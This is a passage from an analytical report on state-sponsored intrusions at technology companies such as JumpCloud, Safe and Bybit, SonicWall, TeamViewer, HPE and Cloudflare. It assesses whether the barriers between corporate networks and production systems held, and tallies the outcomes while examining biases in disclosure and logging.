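3. Early on 23 June an alarm alerted JumpCloud to the engineer's account. Staff cut off its access and replaced the credentials they knew the intruders had obtained.
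4. On 27 June staff noticed that one of the intruders' programs had started. The same day, the intruders inserted data into JumpCloud's database that told certain customers' computers to download malware.
5. On 5 July staff found the inserted data.

JumpCloud caught the compromised account within three days, but doing so did not cancel work the intruders had already scheduled. A company that removes an intruder's access also has to find everything the intruder set up. JumpCloud eventually rebuilt every system it knew the intruders had affected.

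The attack on JumpCloud reached fewer than ten devices at fewer than five customers. An attack that small is hard to spot. On 27 June JumpCloud saw no evidence that the intruders had affected customers, but it found some eight days later.

The company also found that nobody had altered its source code or finished software. Independent rebuilds would not have exposed this attack, because the intruders used the product's normal ability to send commands.

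JumpCloud already restricted access by role. But developers had long-lasting credentials, which Phan called a factor in the attack, and the company found it could isolate production further. It has since begun replacing those credentials with temporary ones. More than one person must now approve any access that could affect customers' devices.

The evidence is fairly good. Outside investigators examined the affected systems, JumpCloud audited its entire database, and the security company CrowdStrike confirmed that North Korea was responsible, according to JumpCloud's earlier updates (Phan (2023), *[Security Update] Incident Details*). Those updates dated the phishing to 22 June, while the final report dated it to 20 June. Production counts as "crossed" and the command system as "used in place".

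### Safe and Bybit, 2025

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large amount of Ether in a "cold wallet", whose signing keys stay offline. Several employees had to approve each transfer through a website run by another company, Safe. On 21 February 2025, they approved what appeared to be a routine transfer within Bybit. According to the security firm NCC Group, they were giving the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers took about $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

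The attackers had altered Safe's live website. Safe and the security firm Mandiant traced the attack to a Safe developer's laptop, which intruders infected on 4 February through a software project the developer had downloaded, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).

#### From a session token to the live site

Safe hosted its website on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform. When a developer logs in to a cloud platform with a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, the developer receives a session token. The developer's software sends the token with every later request, and the platform accepts it as proof of the login. An intruder who copies the token can therefore act as the developer without the password or second factor.

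Safe's developers had to log in again with a second factor every 12 hours, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. A single stolen token would therefore have been useful for half a day at most. Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by a security software company based on several published investigations, gives the sequence of events:

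| Date in February 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | The intruders enter Safe's AWS account with the developer's tokens. They try to register their own second factor and fail. |
| 5–17 | They explore the account. |
| 17 | Traffic shows them sending commands within AWS. |
| 19 | A public web archive saves a copy of Safe's site that contains their code. |
| 21 | They steal the Ether and remove the code. |

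The intruders used the developer's active sessions and timed their work to match the developer's schedule. If they had managed to register their own second factor, they could probably have started new sessions without the developer. The 12-hour limit made the attack more laborious, but they kept access for more than two weeks, presumably because they could take fresh tokens from the infected laptop.

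The tokens also worked from the intruders' own computers. Their requests came through a commercial VPN and were labeled as coming from Kali Linux, an operating system designed for security testing, whereas the developer used a Mac. Safe could have rejected these requests by accepting sessions only from known devices. The intruders might then have sent their requests through the developer's laptop, but they would have had to stay connected to it.

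#### The right to change the site

Safe's website consisted largely of files in an AWS storage area, which users' browsers downloaded and ran. Anyone with permission to change those files could deploy software to the live service and change what customers saw when they approved a payment. Safe described the developer as one of very few staff with higher access.

The attackers' code changed only transactions that involved Bybit's cold wallet or an address they controlled, so the site worked normally for everyone else. The investigation firm Sygnia found that the attackers removed the code two minutes after the theft (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*).

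The Safe Ecosystem Foundation said in a statement that outside researchers found no flaws in the site's source code. As at SolarWinds, reviewing the source would not have helped, because the finished product no longer matched it. Comparing the live files with the version Safe had approved could have revealed the change. The web archive copy shows that the altered code was publicly visible by 19 February, two days before the theft.

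According to Elastic, Sygnia and other investigators found that the attackers had not directly compromised Bybit's systems, yet the company's precautions still failed. Bybit kept its keys offline and required several people to approve each transfer. But the approvers all relied on the same website to see what they were approving, and the offline keys signed the request they approved.

How the intruders altered the site is not fully known. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that they deleted their malware and the laptop's command history, and that Safe warned its findings were preliminary. Elastic lists the developer's exact permissions and how Safe normally releases changes as unknowns. It is also unclear whether the intruders replaced one file or the whole application.

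The evidence for who did it is stronger, since the FBI and Safe both blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. Safe's live site counts as "crossed" because the intruders used a permitted session to get past its login controls. Bybit's signing keys count as "used in place".

### SonicWall, 2025

SonicWall makes firewalls and lets customers back up their settings in its cloud. In early September 2025 it detected suspicious downloads of these backup files. SonicWall's *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience* reports that Mandiant concluded a state-sponsored group had obtained the files through an API call, a request that one program sends to another. Neither company named the state.

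SonicWall first said the theft affected fewer than 5 per cent of its firewalls. Weeks later it acknowledged the intruder had exposed the files of every customer that used the backup service, according to CyberScoop's *SonicWall pins attack on customer portal to undisclosed nation-state*. The files, which a security researcher quoted there called a "treasure trove of sensitive data", contained firewall rules, details of how traffic moved through customers' networks, and encrypted credentials.

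SonicWall's chief executive, Bob VanKirk, said the attack had not affected the company's production network or any customer data. CyberScoop pointed out that the stolen files were customer data. The backup service was also a live service that customers used, so this report counts it as production, though VanKirk evidently used the term more narrowly.

SonicWall did not explain why its system answered the intruder's request. CyberScoop called the intrusion a brute-force attack, meaning the intruder made many guesses, but SonicWall did not say what the intruder was guessing. The outcome for the backup files is therefore "undetermined".

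Investigators found no access to the rest of SonicWall's production environment, but it does not count as "held" because the attack did not test any barrier between the office network and production. The intruder apparently came in through a service for customers, and there is no evidence that they were ever in SonicWall's corporate IT.

### Sessions, deployment rights and backups

The intruders in these cases often used much less than they could reach.

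| Case | Service or data the intruders reached | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Yahoo links | Traffic from hundreds of millions of accounts | About 181 million records sent to the NSA in 30 days |
| Yahoo | Details of more than 500 million accounts | Contents of more than 6,500 accounts read, and more than 30 million accounts opened for their contacts |
| JumpCloud | A service with more than 200,000 customers | Fewer than ten devices at fewer than five customers |
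| Safe | The website for all its users | One customer, about $1.5 billion |
| SonicWall | Files of every customer of its backup service | Unknown |

An alarm for large downloads or widespread faults might have caught Belan's spam scheme, but it would not have caught the attacks through JumpCloud and Safe. To detect those, a company has to know exactly what should be running and look for anything that differs.

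#### Valid sessions

At JumpCloud and Safe, the intruders used an engineer's legitimate access. A second factor verifies who is logging in, but it offers little protection against someone who takes over the session afterwards. Shorter sessions help only if the intruder can't get another token.

Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions is a stronger defence, because the intruder has to deceive or compromise someone else. JumpCloud adopted this requirement after the attack. But Bybit already had several approvers, and the intruders deceived them all by altering one website. Approvers therefore need a way to check requests without relying on the system that sent them.

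#### Deployment rights

Developers need a way to get their work into the live service, so a company cannot remove this connection. It can stop individuals from publishing changes themselves and let only an automated release system do so, after someone has reviewed the changes. An intruder on one developer's laptop would then have to get a change through review or attack the release system, as the SolarWinds intruders did with the build server.

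Controls on software releases would not have been enough at JumpCloud, because the intruders changed data. JumpCloud said it was working to tie access that could affect customers' devices to a request from the customer. If that works, an intruder's command would stand out because no customer had requested it.

#### Backup copies

A backup can contain the same secrets as the original, so it needs the same protection. At Yahoo, Belan took the user database from a backup, and the SonicWall intruder took only backups. A company can encrypt its backups and keep the key in a separate system, so that someone who copies the files cannot read them.

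The credentials in SonicWall's files were encrypted, but that did not protect the other information in them. Customers can replace a stolen password, and Yahoo users who changed theirs unknowingly made the stolen nonces useless. Changing the layout of a network is much harder, so the stolen firewall settings could help an intruder for years.

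## Cases in which the intruder stayed in corporate IT

Some state intruders got into a technology firm's office network and, as far as anyone has found, went no further. Companies tend to credit their separation for this. They may be right, but there are three possible explanations:

- The barrier stopped the intruders, who tried to enter a protected system and failed.
- The company caught them before they tried.
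- They wanted only what corporate IT held, such as email.

Only the first explanation shows that the barrier works. In the other two, the intruders never tested it, so a company with no barrier could have had the same result. Outsiders can sometimes tell the explanations apart if they know how long the intruders stayed, what they looked for and which systems they tried to enter.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
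|---|---|---|
| The barrier stopped them | Records of failed attempts on the protected system | Complete logs that contain no attempts |
| The company caught them first | A short stay, with signs that they were preparing to go further | Weeks or months of unnoticed access |
| They wanted only what corporate IT held | Steady copying of email and documents | Searches for passwords, network plans or ways to log in elsewhere |

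### TeamViewer, 2024

TeamViewer is a German company that makes software for controlling computers remotely. IT departments use it to repair staff computers, and manufacturers use it to maintain machines they have sold. In mid-2024 the company had about 638,000 subscribers among small and medium-sized businesses and more than 4,300 larger customers, according to TeamViewer's *Q2 2024 Earnings Call* (2024). An intruder who took over the service might have been able to reach many of these customers' computers.

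On 26 June 2024 TeamViewer's security staff noticed suspicious behaviour in an ordinary employee's account. The company attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29, the Russian group that had read Microsoft's corporate email a few months earlier. TechTarget's *TeamViewer breached by Russian state actor Midnight Blizzard* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the intruders had stolen the employee's credentials. TeamViewer (2024) issued four statements by the end of June and announced the end of the main investigation in a fifth in July.

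| Date in 2024 | TeamViewer's statement |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Corporate IT is "completely independent" from the product environment. There is no evidence that the attack affected the product or customer data. |
| 28 June, first | The intruders used an ordinary employee's credentials. TeamViewer keeps its servers, networks and accounts "strictly separate" and has no evidence of access to the product. |
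| 28 June, second | The attack "did not touch" the product, the platform that connects customers' computers, or customer data. |
| 30 June | The intruders copied the staff directory, including names, work contact details and encrypted passwords for corporate IT. |
| 4 July | The investigation with Microsoft confirms that the intruders stayed in corporate IT. |

TeamViewer went from saying it had "no evidence" of access to denying that the attack had touched the product between its two statements of 28 June, without publishing new evidence or explaining what it had learned. It claimed complete independence only a day after discovering the attack, so the claim can only have described how it had designed its network. Robert Haist, the company's head of information security, was later more modest in Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamViewer's CISO on Thriving After Russian Cyber-Attack*, saying "we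 try to air gap as much as possible" and that only a very limited number of people should have access to the products' back end. Those people need some way in, so the two environments can't be completely independent.

Microsoft's incident response team, which knew these intruders well from their attack on Microsoft, checked the findings. Microsoft was not disinterested, however. TeamViewer had brought it in and had won a Microsoft partner award, which TeamViewer's chief executive mentioned in the same earnings call in which he thanked Microsoft's experts. Nothing suggests that these ties influenced the investigation. A bigger weakness is that TeamViewer (2024) summarised the results in its own words and did not list the logs that Microsoft had examined. According to TeamViewer's *Annual Report 2024*, the supervisory board discussed the incident on 23 July, but a board depends largely on what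 managers tell it.

Other organisations had to rely on TeamViewer's own account. NCC Group's *Threat Intelligence* (2024) advised customers to remove the software until more was known about the attack. Dark Reading's *TeamViewer Credits Network Segmentation for Rebuffing APT29 Attack* used the case to illustrate the value of layered defences, but relied on the company's statements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Teamviewer* (2024), an entry in a database of state attacks, said it was unclear whether the intruders had compromised any customers.

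The intruders most likely stayed in corporate IT because TeamViewer caught them early. It dated the attack to 26 June, the day it noticed the account, and Haist said his team blocked their access immediately. Defenders used to be taught to watch an intruder for a while and then remove everything at once. Haist thinks waiting is now too risky because advanced groups work much faster. TeamViewer also stopped using passwords for staff logins on the first day, months earlier than planned, which should have made the stolen passwords nearly useless.

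The intruders at TeamViewer probably wanted more than the staff directory, because names and encrypted passwords are mainly useful for taking over more accounts, and the same group had used SolarWinds' software to reach SolarWinds' customers. But TeamViewer's statements do not mention any attempt to enter the product environment. This report counts that environment as "held", though there is little evidence that its isolation kept the intruders out.

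#### The intrusion TeamViewer kept quiet

TeamViewer detected an earlier intrusion in autumn 2016 but confirmed it only in May 2019, after Der Spiegel had reported it, according to SecurityWeek's *TeamViewer Confirms It Was Hacked in 2016*. The intruders used Winnti, malware associated with several groups linked to the Chinese government. A spokesperson said there was strong evidence of a China-linked group but no certainty, so the intruder is a suspected state actor.

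TeamViewer said it had found no evidence that the intruders had stolen customer data or stolen or altered source code. It said it had agreed with the authorities not to inform users, because users did not need to know and disclosure would have made it harder to prosecute the attackers. Other companies may have kept quiet about failed intrusions for similar reasons.

The 2016 intruders had access to TeamViewer's source code, according to Beyond Identity's *TeamViewer confirms undisclosed breach from 2016*. OODA Loop's *Chinese cyberspies breached TeamViewer in 2016* (2019) cites a Der Spiegel report that they had been in the network since 2014. If that is right, they had about two years to copy the code, and TeamViewer's claim that it stopped them before they could do damage is hard to accept. What happened to the code is undetermined. TeamViewer overhauled its data centre afterwards, which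 may have created the stricter separation it described in 2024.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise, 2023

Midnight Blizzard also read email at Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells computer equipment to businesses. The thefts began in May 2023, according to HPE's filing with the US securities regulator, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). The intruders copied a limited number of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and data from a small percentage of mailboxes, some of which belonged to HPE's cybersecurity staff.

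HPE did not discover either theft itself, so it might also have missed the intruders in other systems. Someone notified it about the files in June, and it investigated with outside experts and took steps intended to remove the intruders. In December someone notified it about the mailboxes. HPE thinks the two thefts were probably connected, so its June investigation had apparently missed the mailbox theft, which was the larger one.

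The filing does not mention HPE's production systems. In a later statement quoted by SecurityWeek, HPE said the intruders had accessed only information in users' mailboxes. They got into the mailboxes through a compromised account, according to TechRadar's *HPE starts contacting victims of 2023 Russian cyberattack*. HPE then had specialists search the stolen data for personal information, and in January 2025 it began notifying at least 16 people, as Cyber Daily's *HPE notifies employees of 2023 cyber attack* (2025) reported. Searching the stolen data cannot show whether the intruders tried to enter other systems.

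Early detection does not fit the HPE case, because about seven months passed between the first theft and the second warning. There is also no published record of a failed attempt to reach production. The intruders may have wanted only email, but email, especially that of security staff, can also provide a way into other systems. At Microsoft, the same group used secrets from stolen messages to enter code repositories, and Microsoft disclosed this only in a revised statement seven weeks after its first. HPE has not published a finding about its production systems, so this report does not count them as "held".

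### Cloudflare, 2023

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that delivers and protects other organisations' websites. In October 2023 an intruder at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed four, because staff wrongly believed they were no longer in use. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, describe how intruders used them the following month:

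1. On 14 November they tried to log in to Cloudflare's Okta system and its dashboard, and failed. They did enter a cloud environment that ran an app marketplace, but it had no connection to the global network and held no customer data.
2. On 15 November they got into the company's wiki and bug tracker. They searched the wiki for terms such as "secret" and "token". They eventually opened 202 of its 194,100 pages and 36 of some two million bug reports, including material on Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.
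3. On 16 November they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case they lost the stolen ones.
4. On 22 November they installed a remote-control tool on the server that ran the wiki and bug tracker. Over the next day they viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories. They also tried to enter a server in a São Paulo data centre that Cloudflare had not yet put into service.
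5. On 23 November they added a stolen account to a group of administrators. An automatic alert reached the security team two minutes later, and the team disabled the account 35 minutes after that. The last sign of the intruders came the next morning.

#### The attempts that failed

Cloudflare's logs also recorded attempts to enter its build system, release system and network configuration. The company concluded that all of them had failed, and credited its firewall rules, its access controls and the physical security keys that staff need to log in. The four forgotten credentials belonged to programs, which normally log in without such a key. This is probably why the intruders could use them.

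The intruders clearly wanted more than corporate IT held, and they tried to get it before Cloudflare caught them. After working with others in industry and government, Cloudflare believes they were state attackers seeking lasting access to its global network. It did not name a country, so this is another suspected state intrusion. The material the intruders read supports Cloudflare's view of their aim. They opened bug reports about ways to bypass second-factor checks, and most of the repositories they chose dealt with subjects such as remote access, logins and network management.

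Detection still mattered, because it meant the barrier had to hold for only ten days. The intruders had the code for about two days at most, and might have found a way through with months to study it. One defence was already incomplete, because Cloudflare was not enforcing an access rule for the São Paulo server. This apparently let the intruders try to enter the server before another control refused them. Cloudflare's account mentions no alert before 23 November, so nobody seems to have acted on the earlier failures when they happened.

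#### How Cloudflare checked

CrowdStrike began its own investigation on 26 November and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare, like TeamViewer, brought in the investigators and summarised their conclusions itself. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare presumably relied on many of the same logs, so both could have missed activity that those logs didn't record.

Cloudflare also made checks that depended less on its logs. It examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruders and sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers, whose specialists found no sign of entry. Cloudflare replaced that equipment anyway, along with more than 5,000 production credentials, and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. The work occupied much of its technical staff until 5 January. Few companies would do this much work on systems they believed were untouched, and these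 measures make it much less likely that an intruder went unnoticed.

#### The code that the barrier did not protect

Cloudflare protected its network much better than its source code. The intruders packaged 76 repositories for download, and Cloudflare assumed they had copied them because it could not rule it out. Prince and colleagues argue that code is less valuable to a company that runs a service than to one that distributes software, and that Cloudflare had already published a lot of its own code. They worried more about secrets and flaws in the code. A few of the repositories contained encrypted secrets, which Cloudflare replaced immediately.

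This is a reasonable argument about code in general, but these repositories could have helped the intruders plan a second attack on the network. Cloudflare recognised this danger and intended its repairs partly to make what the intruders had learned useless.

Cloudflare's source code counts as "no separation" because the company kept it in the same group of office tools as its wiki and bug tracker. Cloudflare called those tools production systems, but they did not run its live service. The company's global network, build and release systems count as "held".

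### Why a failed attempt is better evidence than a quiet log

If good logs contain no trace of intruders, the intruders probably did not get in. But this is poor evidence that the barrier stopped them, because good logs would probably have recorded failed attempts too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three explanations start out equally likely and that the logs would record nine out of ten attempts on the barrier. If investigators find no attempts, the probability that the barrier stopped the intruders falls from one in three to about one in twenty. If the logs would record only half of all attempts, it falls to one in five. Gemalto's claim that it had detected no breach of its isolated networks is poor evidence that the barrier worked for the same reason.

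A recorded failed attempt to enter production shows that the intruders wanted to get in, that they had time to try, and that the logs covered the system they attacked. If the record identifies the control that blocked them, the company can learn whether its main defence worked or a second one stopped them, as may have happened in São Paulo.

Intruders may also study a barrier and give up without trying to cross it. The barrier would have worked, but there would be no failed attempt for investigators to find. They could only infer what happened from the documents the intruders had read and what they did next.

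An intruder who fails once may succeed later. DigiNotar's intruder issued a false certificate after eight days of attempts. A company therefore needs records that cover every route into the protected system and continue until it has removed the intruders.

A company that caught its intruders early can still find out whether its barrier would have stopped them. It can hire testers, give them the employee account and access the intruders had, and let them try for several weeks to reach the product. If the testers fail, the company has evidence about the barrier that the intrusion could not provide.

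## What the cases show when counted together

Twenty-one of the intrusions described so far qualify as cases. Many involved several assets with different outcomes, so the table has one row for each asset or group of similar assets with the same outcome. There are 40 labelled rows and one unlabelled row for HPE, which published no finding about its production systems.

In the separation column, "logins" means staff credentials were the only barrier anyone described, and "left outside" means the asset, or a copy of it, had left the protected area. The rows for Microsoft's production systems assume that the controls the company described in 2023 were already in place in earlier years.

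| Firm and year | State | Asset | Separation | Outcome | Route across | Who vouches for the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009–10 | China | Intellectual property | Not described | Undetermined | Unknown | Google |
| Google, 2009–10 | China | Gmail messages | Not described | Held | None found | Google |
| Google, 2009–10 | China | Details of two Gmail accounts | Not described | Undetermined | Unknown | Google |
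| Gemalto, 2010–11 | US and UK | Networks that made SIM keys | No outside connection | Held | None found | Gemalto |
| Gemalto, 2010–11 | US and UK | SIM keys sent to operators | Left outside | Leaked out | Email and file transfer | Leaked GCHQ documents |
| RSA, 2011 | China | Login seeds | Separate network | Crossed | One permitted server | Former staff |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Iran (suspected) | Certificate servers | Separate network | Crossed | Tunnels in permitted connections | Fox-IT |
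| DigiNotar, 2011 | Iran (suspected) | Signing keys | HSM | Used in place | Certificate servers | Fox-IT |
| Juniper, 2012–15 | China (suspected) | Source code | Not described | Undetermined | Unknown | Unnamed insiders, outside researchers |
| Google and Yahoo links, reported 2013 | US and UK | Customer data | Left outside | Leaked out | Cables between data centres | Leaked NSA documents |
| TeamViewer, 2014–16 | China (suspected) | Source code | Not described | Undetermined | Unknown | TeamViewer, Der Spiegel |
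| Yahoo, 2014–16 | Russia | User database | Not described | Undetermined | A backup, location unknown | US prosecutors |
| Yahoo, 2014–16 | Russia | Account tool and login cookies | Not described | Used in place | Yahoo's own tools | US prosecutors |
| Yahoo, 2014–16 | Russia | Code for making cookies | Not described | Undetermined | Unknown | US prosecutors |
| CCleaner, 2017 | China (suspected) | Build server | None | No separation | Office passwords | Avast |
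| CCleaner, 2017 | China (suspected) | Signing key | Not described | Used in place | Normal release process | Avast, Cisco Talos |
| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Russia | Build system | Logins | Crossed | Stolen staff accounts | SolarWinds, CrowdStrike, KPMG |
| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Russia | Signing key | Not described | Used in place | Normal release process | SolarWinds, CrowdStrike |
| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Russia | Source code | Not described | Undetermined | Unknown | SolarWinds |
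| Microsoft, 2020–21 | Russia | Source code | None | No separation | Staff accounts | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, 2020–21 | Russia | Production | Dedicated accounts and computers | Held | None found | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, 2021–23 | China | Signing key | Dedicated accounts and computers | Undetermined | Unknown | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| 3CX, 2022–23 | North Korea | Build systems | Logins | Crossed | Stolen credentials | Mandiant |
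| 3CX, 2022–23 | North Korea | Signing keys | Not described | Used in place | Build servers | Mandiant |
| JumpCloud, 2023 | North Korea | Production | Logins | Crossed | A developer's access | JumpCloud, outside investigators |
| JumpCloud, 2023 | North Korea | System for commanding customers' computers | Logins | Used in place | Data added to the live database | JumpCloud, outside investigators |
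| HPE, 2023 | Russia | Production | Not described | No label | No published finding | HPE |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Unnamed (suspected) | Source code | None | No separation | Forgotten credentials | Cloudflare, CrowdStrike |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Unnamed (suspected) | Build and release systems | Separate network | Held | Attempts failed | Cloudflare, CrowdStrike |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Unnamed (suspected) | Global network | Separate network | Held | Attempts failed | Cloudflare, CrowdStrike |
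| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russia | Source code | None | No separation | Secrets in email | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russia | Passwords and other secrets | Left outside | Leaked out | Email | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russia | Other internal systems | Not described | Undetermined | Unknown | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russia | Customer-facing systems | Dedicated accounts and computers | Held | None found | Microsoft |
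| TeamViewer, 2024 | Russia | Product environment | Separate network | Held | None found | TeamViewer, Microsoft |
| F5, 2025 | China | BIG-IP code | Not described | Undetermined | Unknown | F5 |
| F5, 2025 | China | NGINX code | Not described | Held | None found | F5 |
| F5, 2025 | China | Cloud services | Not described | Held | None found | F5 |
| SonicWall, 2025 | Unnamed | Customers' backup files | Not described | Undetermined | A request to a customer service | SonicWall, Mandiant |
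| Safe and Bybit, 2025 | North Korea | Safe's live website | Logins | Crossed | A developer's session | Safe, outside investigators |
| Safe and Bybit, 2025 | North Korea | Bybit's signing keys | Offline keys | Used in place | The altered website | Outside investigators |

### How often separation held

Without the four "no separation" outcomes and the 11 undetermined ones, 25 remain. Nine of those held, or 36 per cent.

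| Asset | Held | Crossed | Leaked out | Used in place | No separation | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and other secrets | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Source code and intellectual property | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Build systems | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Live services, customer data and other systems | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 11 |

The record is least informative about source code. Investigators could explain how intruders reached it only where the company had let ordinary staff read it. Six of the nine barriers that held protected live services, but for four of those the only evidence is the company's own statement.

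The next table sorts the same outcomes by the kind of separation. "Failed" combines crossed, leaked out and used in place.

| Separation | Held | Failed | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Separate network | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Dedicated accounts and computers | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| HSM or offline keys | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No outside connection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asset left outside | 0 | 3 | 0 |
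| Not described | 3 | 4 | 10 |

There are too few cases to rank the barriers from logins at the bottom to dedicated computers near the top, and part of the pattern is circular. SolarWinds and 3CX are in the "logins" row because intruders got through with stolen credentials and neither company described any other barrier. Both "held" results for dedicated computers come from Microsoft, which also lost a signing key from such an environment without learning how. The HSM and the offline wallet failed in a limited sense, since no investigator reported that the intruders had copied the keys.

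The largest row is "not described", with 17 of the 36 outcomes. Companies often say that an asset was safe, or that an intruder took it, without saying what protected it.

### How fragile the count is

The 36 per cent depends heavily on how one treats the doubtful cases.

| Counting rule | All cases | Without suspected states |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out undetermined outcomes | 9 of 25 (36%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
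| Count undetermined outcomes as failures | 9 of 36 (25%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| Count undetermined outcomes as held | 20 of 36 (56%) | 16 of 29 (55%) |
| Leave out undetermined outcomes, but count "used in place" as held | 16 of 25 (64%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Accept "held" only with a recorded failed attempt | 2 of 18 (11%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |

Counting all 11 undetermined outcomes as held gives an implausibly high upper limit, because in nine of them the intruders evidently saw, took, changed or used the asset. The other two are SolarWinds' code, where the company could not tell what the stolen files contained, and TeamViewer's code in 2016, which nobody has shown the intruders copied. If only those two count as held and the other nine count as failures, the share that held is 31 per cent.

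Leaving out the cases where state involvement was only suspected barely changes most of the shares, but it removes Cloudflare, the only company to publish a record of intruders trying to enter the protected systems and failing every time. The best evidence that a barrier worked therefore comes from an intrusion whose attribution to a state is weaker.

The fourth rule is based on whether intruders could copy the asset, not whether they could use it. This distinction matters a lot for signing keys. But the rule is generous to 3CX, because intruders on its build servers might have copied the keys too.

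Several rows can also come from one intrusion. Of the 21 intrusions, 16 include at least one barrier with a known outcome, and in seven of those 16 at least one barrier held. In five of the seven, the intruders reached source code or other intellectual property elsewhere in the company.

### How the intruders got across

All six crossings used connections that the company needed for its own work, such as an administrator's login, a developer's session or a permitted link between servers. The intruders had taken over an account or a machine that the isolation controls allowed through, so they did not have to defeat those controls.

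The intruders used seven assets without copying them. In five of these cases, they also crossed the isolation boundary during the same intrusion, so the two results aren't independent.

Two of the 19 failures came from copies kept outside the production environment, namely the SIM keys on their way to operators and the secrets in Microsoft's email. The true number is probably higher, because Yahoo's database came from a backup, SonicWall's files were backups, and Microsoft thinks its signing key got out through operational errors. If all three belong in this group, the total is five. The cables at Google and Yahoo are the only case where the failure was in a link between sites.

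Suppliers and acquired firms mostly gave intruders a way into the company, not a way across its internal barriers. Five of the 21 cases began with another company's software, staff or systems: two at Microsoft and one each at 3CX, Cloudflare and Bybit. That is a much larger share than in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the security firm Mandiant's annual summary of its investigations. Intruders got in through a third party in 5 per cent of the 2025 investigations where Mandiant could identify the way in. The figures are not directly comparable, because Mandiant includes ordinary criminals and lists altered software separately.

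#### Flaws in the barrier itself

Only the 2023 Microsoft case clearly shows a barrier failing because of a defect in its own design or code. Exchange Online accepted a consumer key for business mail when it should have refused it. But that barrier separated two groups of customers, not corporate IT from production. DigiNotar's firewall exceptions and weak password were poor configuration. No published case describes a state intruder breaking an HSM or a firewall through an unknown flaw to reach a protected system.

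The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that these products are sound. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that cloud providers do not always disclose flaws in their own infrastructure when customers do not need to act, so a provider might repair a defective barrier without telling anyone. Some of the 11 cases with undetermined outcomes could also involve a defective barrier. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings (Kutscher, 2026), estimates that attackers begin exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a fix exists.

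### What the published record leaves out

#### Disclosure rules

Since December 2023, a US securities rule has required listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. An intruder who reads some office email but does not enter production may have no material effect, in which case the company does not have to report the incident under this rule. The rule also does not require companies to publish technical details that would hamper their response, so a filing can comply without describing the barrier around production or how an intruder crossed it.

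The rule lets a company delay disclosure if the Attorney General decides that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. F5 (2025) dated the decision in its case to 12 September, 34 days after it discovered the intrusion and 33 days before it told customers. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* attributed the delay to law enforcement considerations. Delayed cases enter the record later, so a count made at any given date will miss the intrusions that companies and governments are still keeping secret.

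#### Intrusions nobody noticed

The known cases leave out failed intrusions that went unreported, which makes barriers look worse than they are, and crossings that went undetected, which makes them look better. There could be many undetected crossings. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), the median espionage intrusion in its 2025 investigations went undetected for 122 days, against 14 days for all intrusions. Attackers alerted the victim in 14 per cent of all investigations, which extortionists have reason to do but spies do not.

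The Microsoft key theft nearly went undetected, which would have left it out of this count. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few if any of the other victims had bought the log that exposed it. Few organisations analysed that log in detail, and smaller ones would have struggled to do so.

#### Missing logs and corrected accounts

Expired logs generally favour the company, because a crossing into production that they would have shown is instead counted as undetermined, or can be reported as "no evidence of access" if nobody noticed it. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden remote-access program, lasted 393 days on average, while Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. A company that keeps logs for only 90 days may therefore have no record of how the intruders entered or what they did in the first ten months. Google Cloud reports that some state intruders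 remained undetected for more than five years.

A smaller effect works in the other direction. Mandiant warns that companies without logs may have to assume and disclose the worst case. Cloudflare did this when it treated 76 repositories as stolen, but it did not treat its global network as compromised.

Companies also write most of the accounts themselves, and early accounts tend to understate the damage. Microsoft, SonicWall and JumpCloud all later reported more than they first had. Microsoft first told the US Commerce Department that Storm-0558 had taken the department's data on 21 June 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that later logs showed access from 6 June. A "held" label based on a company's first statement is therefore more likely to change than one based on a finished investigation.

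#### How far the biases could move the result

The effect of selective publication is simple to calculate if one knows how often each kind of case becomes public:

published odds of holding = true odds × (share of held cases published ÷ share of failures published)

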